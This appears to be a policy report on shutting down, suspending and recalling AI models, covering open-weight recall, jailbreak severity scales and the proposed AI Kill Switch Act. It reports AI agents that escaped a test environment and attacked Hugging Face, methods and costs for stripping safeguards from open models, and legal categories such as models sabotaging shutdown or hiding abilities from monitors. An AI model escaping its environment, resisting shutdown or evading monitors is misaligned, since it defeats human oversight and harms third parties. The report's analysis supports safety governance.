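In 76 of the 241 stops, a company or other private organisation itself decided to stop the system. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops and courts ordered 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch, caused only 32 of the stops.

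Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the incidents without one, someone could have used an existing switch or legal power and did not. The table divides the other 632, in which legal authority or technical means was missing, by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as misinformation | 236 | 50 |
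| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

In 18 of the 51 technical gaps, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and the physical harm was mostly self-harm or the result of bad medical advice. A provider can easily switch off a chatbot, so the missing technology was presumably a way to recognise a dangerous conversation in time. For models run on a provider's servers, detecting danger may therefore be a bigger problem than switching the model off.

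The study has considerable limits. The database covers only reported incidents, and people are unlikely to report a filter that prevented a harm, so the true share of stops may be higher. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the incidents Perez kept, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five. There is no measure of agreement for the split between legal and technical gaps. Most incidents in the database concern matters such as deepfakes, defamation and biased decisions, so the database is a weak guide to how often companies would suspend a whole frontier model.

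### What a shutdown leaves behind

If Heron's maker shuts the model down on its own servers, customers may still be able to reach it through a cloud company, so a shutdown has to cover those routes too. Anthropic, for example, also offers its models through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

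O'Brien and colleagues therefore want providers to record who hosts each model and to require any partner that has access to the weights to carry out restrictions or shutdowns. A repair may also need testing on each platform, because hosts can add their own safeguards. Ansari notes, for instance, that Google runs a separate filter on images its customers send to Anthropic's models.

Cutting off customers also doesn't stop the company's own staff from using the model or its own agents from running. OpenAI agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Perez notes that Hugging Face blocked the attack without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The ability to shut a system down is of little use until someone knows which system is responsible.

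The effects of agents' earlier actions remain too. If the security firm's software used Heron to install a program on a client's server, the program keeps running after Heron stops. The firm has to find and remove it. The provider's logs might help, but they may no longer exist. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their data. The tester found Heron's fault three months after release, so under a 30-day rule the logs from the first two months would be gone.

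A shutdown also doesn't affect a model that someone has trained on Heron's answers. A rival's model, for example, has its own weights on the rival's computers, and Heron's maker may not know it exists. But if a customer trained a version of Heron itself on the provider's servers, the provider can withdraw that version along with the original.

Finally, the company has to decide what to do with Heron's stored weights. The toolkit includes destroying a model and its associated data, but the company needs the weights to develop and test a repair, and an authority may want to repeat its evaluation. It makes sense to guard the weights more strictly against theft during a suspension and delete them only after a final withdrawal.

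### A bank that loses its model

Suppose a bank's fraud software sends Heron 2,000 suspicious payments a day. Heron clears 1,600 of them, and 20 employees check the other 400, or 20 each. The authority then suspends Heron for 19 days. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that customers went without Fable 5 for the same length of time. During the suspension, the bank's software gets an error for every payment, and the employees can still check only 400 of the 2,000 each day.

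The bank can switch to an older model that clears 1,400 payments a day. It needs five days to adapt its software and test the results. The size of the backlog depends on when it does this work:

| The bank's position | Payments waiting after 19 days |
|---|---|
| It has no fallback | 30,400 |
| It adapts the older model after the suspension begins | 10,800 |
| It tested the older model in advance, or had five days' notice | 3,800 |
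| It tested the model in advance, and employees check 30 payments each | 0 |

The bank would probably start releasing some payments unchecked or refusing them long before the backlog reached 30,400. Some customers would lose money to fraud, and others would miss a rent payment.

A fallback can be another AI model, but O'Brien and colleagues also suggest ordinary software or human staff. They want contracts to require a fallback plan wherever an interruption could cause serious harm. A model from the same provider is convenient, but an order may cover several of that provider's models. Another company's model is safer in that respect, unless it has the same fault and the authority stops it too. O'Brien and colleagues also note that it is sometimes better not to depend on AI at all, such as in deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

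Five days' notice would prevent 7,000 delayed payments at the bank in this example, but would also give attackers five more days with Heron. The delay may be acceptable when the danger is uncertain or hard to exploit. If people are already misusing the model, a better approach is to warn the most vulnerable customers privately as the shutdown begins. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers first and helping them find a replacement, while an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers.

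A staged shutdown could keep the bank connected while the public loses access, but attackers might break into the accounts of approved customers. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company cuts off everyone, including approved customers, because of this risk. The risk would be smaller if the provider also removed functions the bank doesn't need, such as writing code.

Contracts can make a provider reluctant to restrict or suspend a model. If it has guaranteed 99.9% availability, a long suspension could mean paying compensation, and customers may leave for a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exempting emergency restrictions from such guarantees and agreeing on refunds beforehand. They also suggest that AI companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do.

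Customers may not get the same service back after a suspension ends. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests. Subscribers on several plans could use the model for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they needed usage credits.

### Military systems without a vendor's off switch

The US government wants to prevent companies from switching off AI systems that its armed forces depend on. In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It instructs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company is able to disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this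 a demand for no "kill switches".

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The White House also wants agencies to be able to quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors, which would give them a fallback if one vendor failed.

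The government has a good reason for this policy, since soldiers could die if a system stopped working during an operation. It also wants to keep control itself. The memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action. In effect, it transfers the power to shut a system off from the company to the government.

This could make safety repairs slower. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but the company would still be able to. Removing that ability would probably mean running a separate copy on government computers. If Heron's maker then developed a new classifier, officials might have to approve it as a material modification before the military's copy received it. The memorandum's public text sets no deadline for answering an urgent request for approval.

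O'Brien and colleagues instead recommend that developers keep control over access so they can act when a model proves dangerous. But a developer has little control over a copy on a government's own computers. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms and found none adequate against an uncooperative state running a model on its own infrastructure. A contract could partly address this by requiring the agency to install an urgent safety repair within a fixed time, or to record who decided to keep using the faulty version and why.

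## What does recall mean for a model whose weights have been published?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the model completely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting open models, quotes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". An authority can still slow the spread of a dangerous model and limit who profits from it.

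In the earlier example, Heron's maker knew of one outside copy, at the hospital group. Suppose it had instead put the weights on a public website, and 10,000 people had downloaded them before the tester found the fault. The company could delete the page in minutes, but it wouldn't know who most of those people were. Those who wanted to exploit the fault would be the most likely to keep their copies. Even if 99% of the 10,000 heard about the fault and deleted theirs, 100 copies would remain, and any one of their owners could upload the model again.

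### What happened when hosts removed models

In 2024, Microsoft researchers released an open model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded it before the deletion and then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models.

A larger removal followed in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users had made pornography of people without their consent with these models. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the models disappeared. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the files, and more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make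 deepfake porn* describes a public tool that let anyone search this archive. Most of the files were small add-ons to a larger image model, so they were much easier to copy than a frontier model would be. Still, the case shows that advance notice gives people time to save copies of a downloadable model, even though five days' warning would help a bank that relies on a model served through an API.

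In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The user who altered it had advertised it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found in November that the same user still offered other unrestricted models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

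| Removal | What disappeared | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | WizardLM 2, within hours of release | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Civitai, from May 2025 | Models imitating real people | Over 5,000 copies on Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, October 2026 | One GLM-5.3 version marketed for hacking | Similar versions from the same user and others |

These removals all had some use, because taking down a popular page at least makes casual misuse less convenient. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone goes further.

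### How easily users can remove safeguards

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers and train away its learned refusals. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal activity could determine whether it refused a request, and free software now uses this finding to switch refusals off without further training.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well open models withstand such changes. They attacked each of 21 models, five of which had extra defences, in nine ways, including training on harmful examples and altering the model's internal signals. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, as a patient attacker might. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly it complied. An attack counted only if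 the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because an incompetent model is little use to an attacker even if it agrees to everything.

Every model had at least one weakness that raised its score above 0.74. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) reached 0.86 to 0.90. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model got only about 18% on the knowledge test with the defence, compared with 45% without it. Even training on harmless data weakened some refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could damage the safeguards by accident.

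Most of these models were small, but in a more limited test, a model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a current model, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI. Removing the safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

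### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. In the stricter version, they removed all of these documents, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, they used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests but knew much less about the dangerous topics.

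The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, using up to 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtering held up far longer than protections added after training, which typically fail within several hundred steps. But when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer the question. Another protection, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both retrained and given the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

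Three experiments from 2026 tried to make filtering more durable or tested its limits:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this took 13 times as much retraining as undoing a standard "unlearning" method, which makes a finished model forget. Removing whole documents took only 1.5 times as much.
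- Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the data for models that predict how proteins behave. The largest had 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at viral proteins but not at others. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the ability for $47 to $79 in computing.
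- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical texts and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting such texts. With 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

The last result is a twentyfold improvement, and the advantage grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model tested. However, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that training on even the 305 million tokens used on the *Deep Ignorance* models would now cost less than $100. They acknowledge that an attacker's real obstacles are finding suitable data and knowing how to retrain a model. These would stop many people, but probably not a well-organised group.

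A developer must apply these methods before it publishes the weights, so they can't remove a danger that somebody discovers afterwards. They also work best for specialised knowledge, such as facts about viruses, but Heron's ability to attack industrial control systems comes largely from general programming skill, which its maker could hardly filter out without ruining the product.

### What an authority can still do

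Suppose the authority learns of Heron's new score after the weights are public. It has several options, none of which reaches every copy:

| Step | Whom it affects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | People who have not yet downloaded Heron | Everyone who has, and users of foreign sites |
| Ending the licence | Users who respect the licence's terms | Anyone willing to ignore them |
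| Orders to companies that run Heron for others | Their customers | People with their own hardware |
| Ban on commercial use | Businesses that obey the law | Criminals and private users |
| Warnings | Users who read them | Users who want the fault |
| Stronger defences | Potential victims, whoever attacks them | Victims who cannot install them |

Removal is most useful in the first hours, before many people have copied the files, but the legal power to order it is uncertain. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act covers only a model's provider. In the United States, Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as constitutionally protected speech, but that any licensing system for them should have free-speech protections either way. A court might therefore want to review a removal order, and the files would keep spreading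 if they stayed online during the review.

A licence may give the developer no right to end it. Apache 2.0, which many open models use, describes its grant of rights as irrevocable. Other licences let the developer terminate if a user breaks the terms, but that wouldn't apply to a hospital that runs Heron properly. A developer that wants to be able to end the licence in a recall would have to write that right into it before release, and businesses might then choose a competitor's model.

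Orders to companies that run models reach further. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. People who can't afford such hardware usually pay an inference company, which runs open models and sells access to them through an API. That company knows which models it offers and can switch Heron off as easily as Heron's maker could. A cloud company that only rents out chips may not know what its customers run on them, so to comply with an order it would have to monitor them or respond to tips. Neither order would stop a group with its own servers from running a model, and if a dangerous model is small enough to fit on a personal device, neither would stop anyone from running it there.

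Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. American proposals for a shutdown power would do little about published weights, since the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only hosted services.

A ban on commercial use would remove Heron from hospitals, banks and software products. That is worthwhile if the model endangers its users, for example by giving wrong drug doses. The ban would do little about Heron's hacking ability, because few of the people it stops would attack a water-treatment plant. It could even increase the danger by taking the model away from security firms that use it to find weaknesses.

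A warning can protect users without forbidding anything. The hospital, for example, could respond to one by installing a classifier on its own copy of the model. But the warning should describe the fix, not the prompt that exposes the fault.

Stronger defences are the only measure in the table that works against an attacker who already has the weights. If Heron can exploit a certain kind of control system, the authority can tell the manufacturers privately, help them prepare updates and make sure the most exposed plants install them first. Anthropic followed this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Defences take time, however, and some dangers, such as pathogens, cannot be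 countered with an update distributed in days.

### What it is worth to be able to undo a release

The value of an off switch can be estimated in money. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaw would cause $1 billion of damage a month for as long as attackers could use the model. If the provider keeps the weights and testers examine the model every six months, it takes about five months to find a new danger and act, by the earlier estimate. If the weights are public, suppose the damage continues for 36 months, until the model is too old to matter. The expected loss is

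probability of a flaw × damage per month × months of exposure

The expected loss is 0.05 × $1 billion × 5 = $250 million for the model on its provider's servers and 0.05 × $1 billion × 36 = $1.8 billion for the published model. Being able to undo the release is therefore worth $1.55 billion. Under these assumptions, publishing the weights would be worthwhile only if it brought extra benefits of more than about $43 million a month over the 36 months.

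Those benefits are the largest omission from the calculation. Researchers can examine an open model's internals, small companies can adapt it cheaply, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records off-site. For a widely used model, these benefits could easily exceed $43 million a month, but they are spread over many people and hard to measure.

The calculation also assumes that the damage stays constant, although it would probably fall as potential victims improved their defences. It assumes that the provider's off switch always works, although thieves might already have stolen the weights. Finally, the average loss doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A published model would have a 5% chance of causing $36 billion in damage of this kind and would otherwise cause none. A government may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the $36 billion outcome.

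The calculation depends most on whether substitutes exist. Suppose another developer publishes an equally dangerous model seven months after Heron's release. From then on, attackers have that model whether or not Heron's weights are public. Publishing Heron therefore gives them only two extra months of access, from the fifth month to the seventh, at an expected cost of $100 million. If the rival model appears after four months, publishing Heron gives them no extra time. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, and a rival may publish sooner because Heron's maker did.

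### How far open models trail

AISI estimates that leading open models lag four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so seven months and four months are both realistic figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, AISI put the gap at four to eight months, based on data from outside the institute.

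Individual models vary widely around the average. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than earlier open models in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. GLM-5.3 came closer to matching an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. When tested on writing working attacks on a known flaw in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks in other software, it gained full control in 4%, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

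Zhipu AI thus published GLM-5.3, whose abilities were roughly comparable to those Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release about five months earlier. The model was still behind the frontier, because Anthropic had more capable models by then.

### Staged release or immediate publication?

One side of the debate wants developers to wait before publishing weights and to leave a wider safety margin when they do. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends staged release as one of its controls. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. A developer today might first offer a model only through its own API, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them if no serious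 problems emerged.

To estimate the benefit using the earlier figures, suppose Heron's maker runs the model on its own servers for six months, then has testers look for the flaw with an 80% chance of finding it. If they find it, the company stops the model after six months of damage. If they miss it, the company publishes the weights and the damage lasts the full 36 months. The expected exposure for a flawed model is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 36 = 12 months, and the expected loss is $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. However, nobody outside the company gets the benefits of open weights during those six months, and the delay doesn't help against abilities that only later software will bring out.

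This is why a published model needs a wider margin. By the earlier calculation, Heron needed an initial score under 18% to stay below the authority's 40% limit after one improvement in agent software. To stay below it after a second improvement of the same size, Heron would need a score under 8%. An API-served model can be retested before the second improvement arrives, but a published one has to be safe against everything people will discover while it is still useful. The score should also come from a version that testers have retrained and stripped of its safeguards, since users will be able to do the same.

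Supporters of open weights reply that such margins would block models that add little risk. For example, an open model could already reproduce the behaviour behind Fable 5's suspension. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer run, because victims often don't know which model an attacker used and investigations can take months.

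Their argument about defenders is stronger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and notes that the United States was then considering a ban on open weights. Vetted access, such as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, gives selected defenders a model sooner. A small water company is unlikely to be selected, but it can get an open-weight model later without applying.

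Because open weights cannot be recalled, they also protect users from an arbitrary or mistaken shutdown. Vonk values a model on one's own machine because nobody can take it away, raise its price or quietly change it. When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, customers around the world lost it for reasons they could not check or contest. An organisation with its own copy of an open model could have kept running it.

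Neither position requires a complete ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which warned about GLM-5.3, had joined Nvidia in July in opposing blanket bans. A national ban might not work either. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models, and all four are Chinese, so an American order to stop publishing would not bind their developers.

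The case for delaying release is strongest when a model would be the first with open weights to reach a dangerous level of ability, because no substitute exists and defenders have had no time to prepare. It is weak if people can already download an equally capable model. A delay of a few months would let defenders repair much of the software that a model could hack, but it would do little about biological weapons. For those, a developer would need better evidence that the model lacks the ability, including after retraining and with the relevant texts in its prompt.

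## What evidence and procedure should a suspension require?

An authority that doubts a model's safety can err by leaving a dangerous model in use or by suspending a safe one and needlessly depriving customers of a service. Waiting for better evidence reduces the risk of suspending a safe model, but people can misuse a dangerous one in the meantime.

### How sure does the authority need to be?

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if the authority wrongly leaves it in use, and F the loss if the authority wrongly stops a safe model. Leaving the model in use has an expected loss of p × L, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

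p > F / (F + L)

Suppose that mistakenly stopping Heron for three days would cost its maker and customers $30 million. A mistaken 30-day suspension would cost them $300 million, and a mistaken withdrawal $3 billion. The table shows how probable the danger must be before each measure is worthwhile:

| Loss if a dangerous Heron stays in use | Three-day stop | 30-day suspension | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
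| $300 million | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| $3 billion | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| $30 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The authority can order a short stop while it tests a reported flaw. Suppose it receives a report of a flaw in Heron that could cause $3 billion of damage, and 5% of such reports are right. That risk justifies a three-day stop but not a 30-day suspension. During the three days, testers try to reproduce the flaw. They succeed 95% of the time if the flaw is serious, and appear to succeed 10% of the time if it isn't. A success raises the probability of danger from 5% to 33%, which justifies a 30-day suspension but not a withdrawal. A failure lowers it to 0.3%, and Heron should return to service.

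This works only if the testers can finish in three days. If they can't, officials may be tempted to keep renewing the stop, and ten three-day stops in a row are as disruptive as one 30-day suspension. Each renewal should therefore require more evidence than the last.

The formula is less helpful for extreme harms. An authority that stopped models for three days on a 0.1% chance of a $30 billion disaster would stop about 999 safe models for every dangerous one. Stopping the safe models would cost about $30 billion, so the policy would only just break even. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and an official could use such a number to justify stopping almost any model. The law should require a concrete finding that somebody else can check, however large the feared harm.

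### How serious is a jailbreak?

The existence of a jailbreak can't be the finding that justifies a suspension, because skilled testers can find one in almost any model. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security. An authority needs to know how much a particular jailbreak helps an attacker.

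After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor adds four scores to determine the level. Two of these are capability gain, which measures how much the jailbreak helps with hacking itself, and ease of weaponisation, which measures how much work and skill with language models an attacker needs.

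The outside tester's prompt that got Heron to write code for attacking water-treatment plants can serve as an example. The scores below are invented, and for simplicity every axis runs from 0 to 4, the top score Anthropic uses for capability gain:

| Axis | What it measures | Reported privately | Posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | 3 | 3 |
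| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 8 | 11 |

The code would save an expert weeks of work but still needs corrections, so capability gain gets a 3. The prompt works on several makes of control system but not on other targets, and an attacker would have to try it repeatedly and pick out the usable answers. The tester needed weeks to find the prompt and told only the company. If somebody posts it online, discoverability rises to 4 and the other scores stay the same.

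The total gives a provisional level that the assessor may raise but not lower. For example, the assessor may raise it if the company has no quick repair, or if a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, as working code for attacking a water supply might be.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else could would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing, because ordinary scanners already detect it. As IT Brief New Zealand points out, the baseline for judging capability gain changes over time. Heron's rating would likewise fall to CJS-0 if a freely available model could write the same code.

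The dispute of June 2026 was mostly about capability gain. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic maintained, the bypass would rate at or near CJS-0. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute, but both sides would have known which test to run. Anthropic's list of permitted and blocked uses, published with the scale, classes repairing known flaws as benign and developing exploits as a "high-risk dual use" that the company intends to block. By that standard, only the exploit code in Amazon's two-part finding was a failure.

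Security researchers submit possible Fable jailbreaks to Anthropic for review, so for now the developer judges the severity of flaws in its own product. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, receive the reports instead, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. CNAS's criteria are similar to Anthropic's, but they also include "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth is a useful addition because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do more damage than a model that gives one bad answer.

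In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed what appears to be a successor to Anthropic's scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the proposed ratings for capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. They are in the style of CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. A shared scale makes it harder for one company to play down its flaws, although the Forum's members sell the models the scale would rate.

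A scale for jailbreaks doesn't cover every danger. Heron's score rose from 20% to 45% with new agent software, without anyone bypassing its safeguards. For cases like that, the authority needs a limit on measured ability.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is dated 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The details below come from a House draft dated 13 July.

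The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offer it to others through an API or another hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition could exempt a new model in its first year, because it had no sales the year before. On that reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, since the bill requires the department to update the definitions every year.

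Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, and the secretary would have to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

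The secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
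- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would check compliance through an audit or inspection. The secretary would also have to explain the order in a report to Congress. The duties to preserve evidence and confirm the stop improve on most of the laws in Perez's survey.

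The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Fines would go up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary duties and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

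The bill has no time limit on a suspension and no conditions for a model's return. A company could lose its request for reconsideration after a week and still not know what it had to fix.

#### Two cases the bill would miss

The bill would let the government respond quickly to a disaster, but it gives the secretary no power to act on a warning of one, because a newly discovered jailbreak or ability isn't a covered incident. Heron's score of 45% wouldn't count, because it came from a test and nobody had used the new ability. The jailbreak that got past Egret's classifiers wouldn't count either, at least until someone used it in a real attack. The same is true of the bypass in Amazon's report on Fable.

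The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is a harder case. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, two days before the bill was introduced. The attack involved one of its GPT models and another it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Roll Call, is that the internal evaluation prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks.

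If ordinary customers had been using the models, the attack would probably have counted as loss of control. Because it began in a test, OpenAI could argue that the bill's exclusion for testing applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The unreleased model raises another problem because the bill covers only companies that make a system available to others.

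Excluding tests makes sense because companies would test less if every alarming result could trigger a shutdown. That reason doesn't apply when a model being tested breaks into someone else's computers. The bill could keep the exclusion for results inside a test and drop it for any effect on outside systems.

### The Senate draft and Amodei's proposal

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under discussion in the Senate that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI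 Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Stan notes that the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A power to block a release would come too late for Heron, which was already on sale when the new agent software appeared. The duty to prevent harm might help more if it continued after release.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the Senate bill the most likely route to action that year. On 29 September, the day the companies signed the voluntary White House accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. It was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

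Dario Amodei published a more detailed plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June, two days before the government stopped Anthropic's models. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the release of unsafe ones should be "blocked or reversed". Under his plan, independent testers would assess each model's risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other risks. Eight days before Anthropic published its plan, OpenAI had proposed evaluators who could not block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

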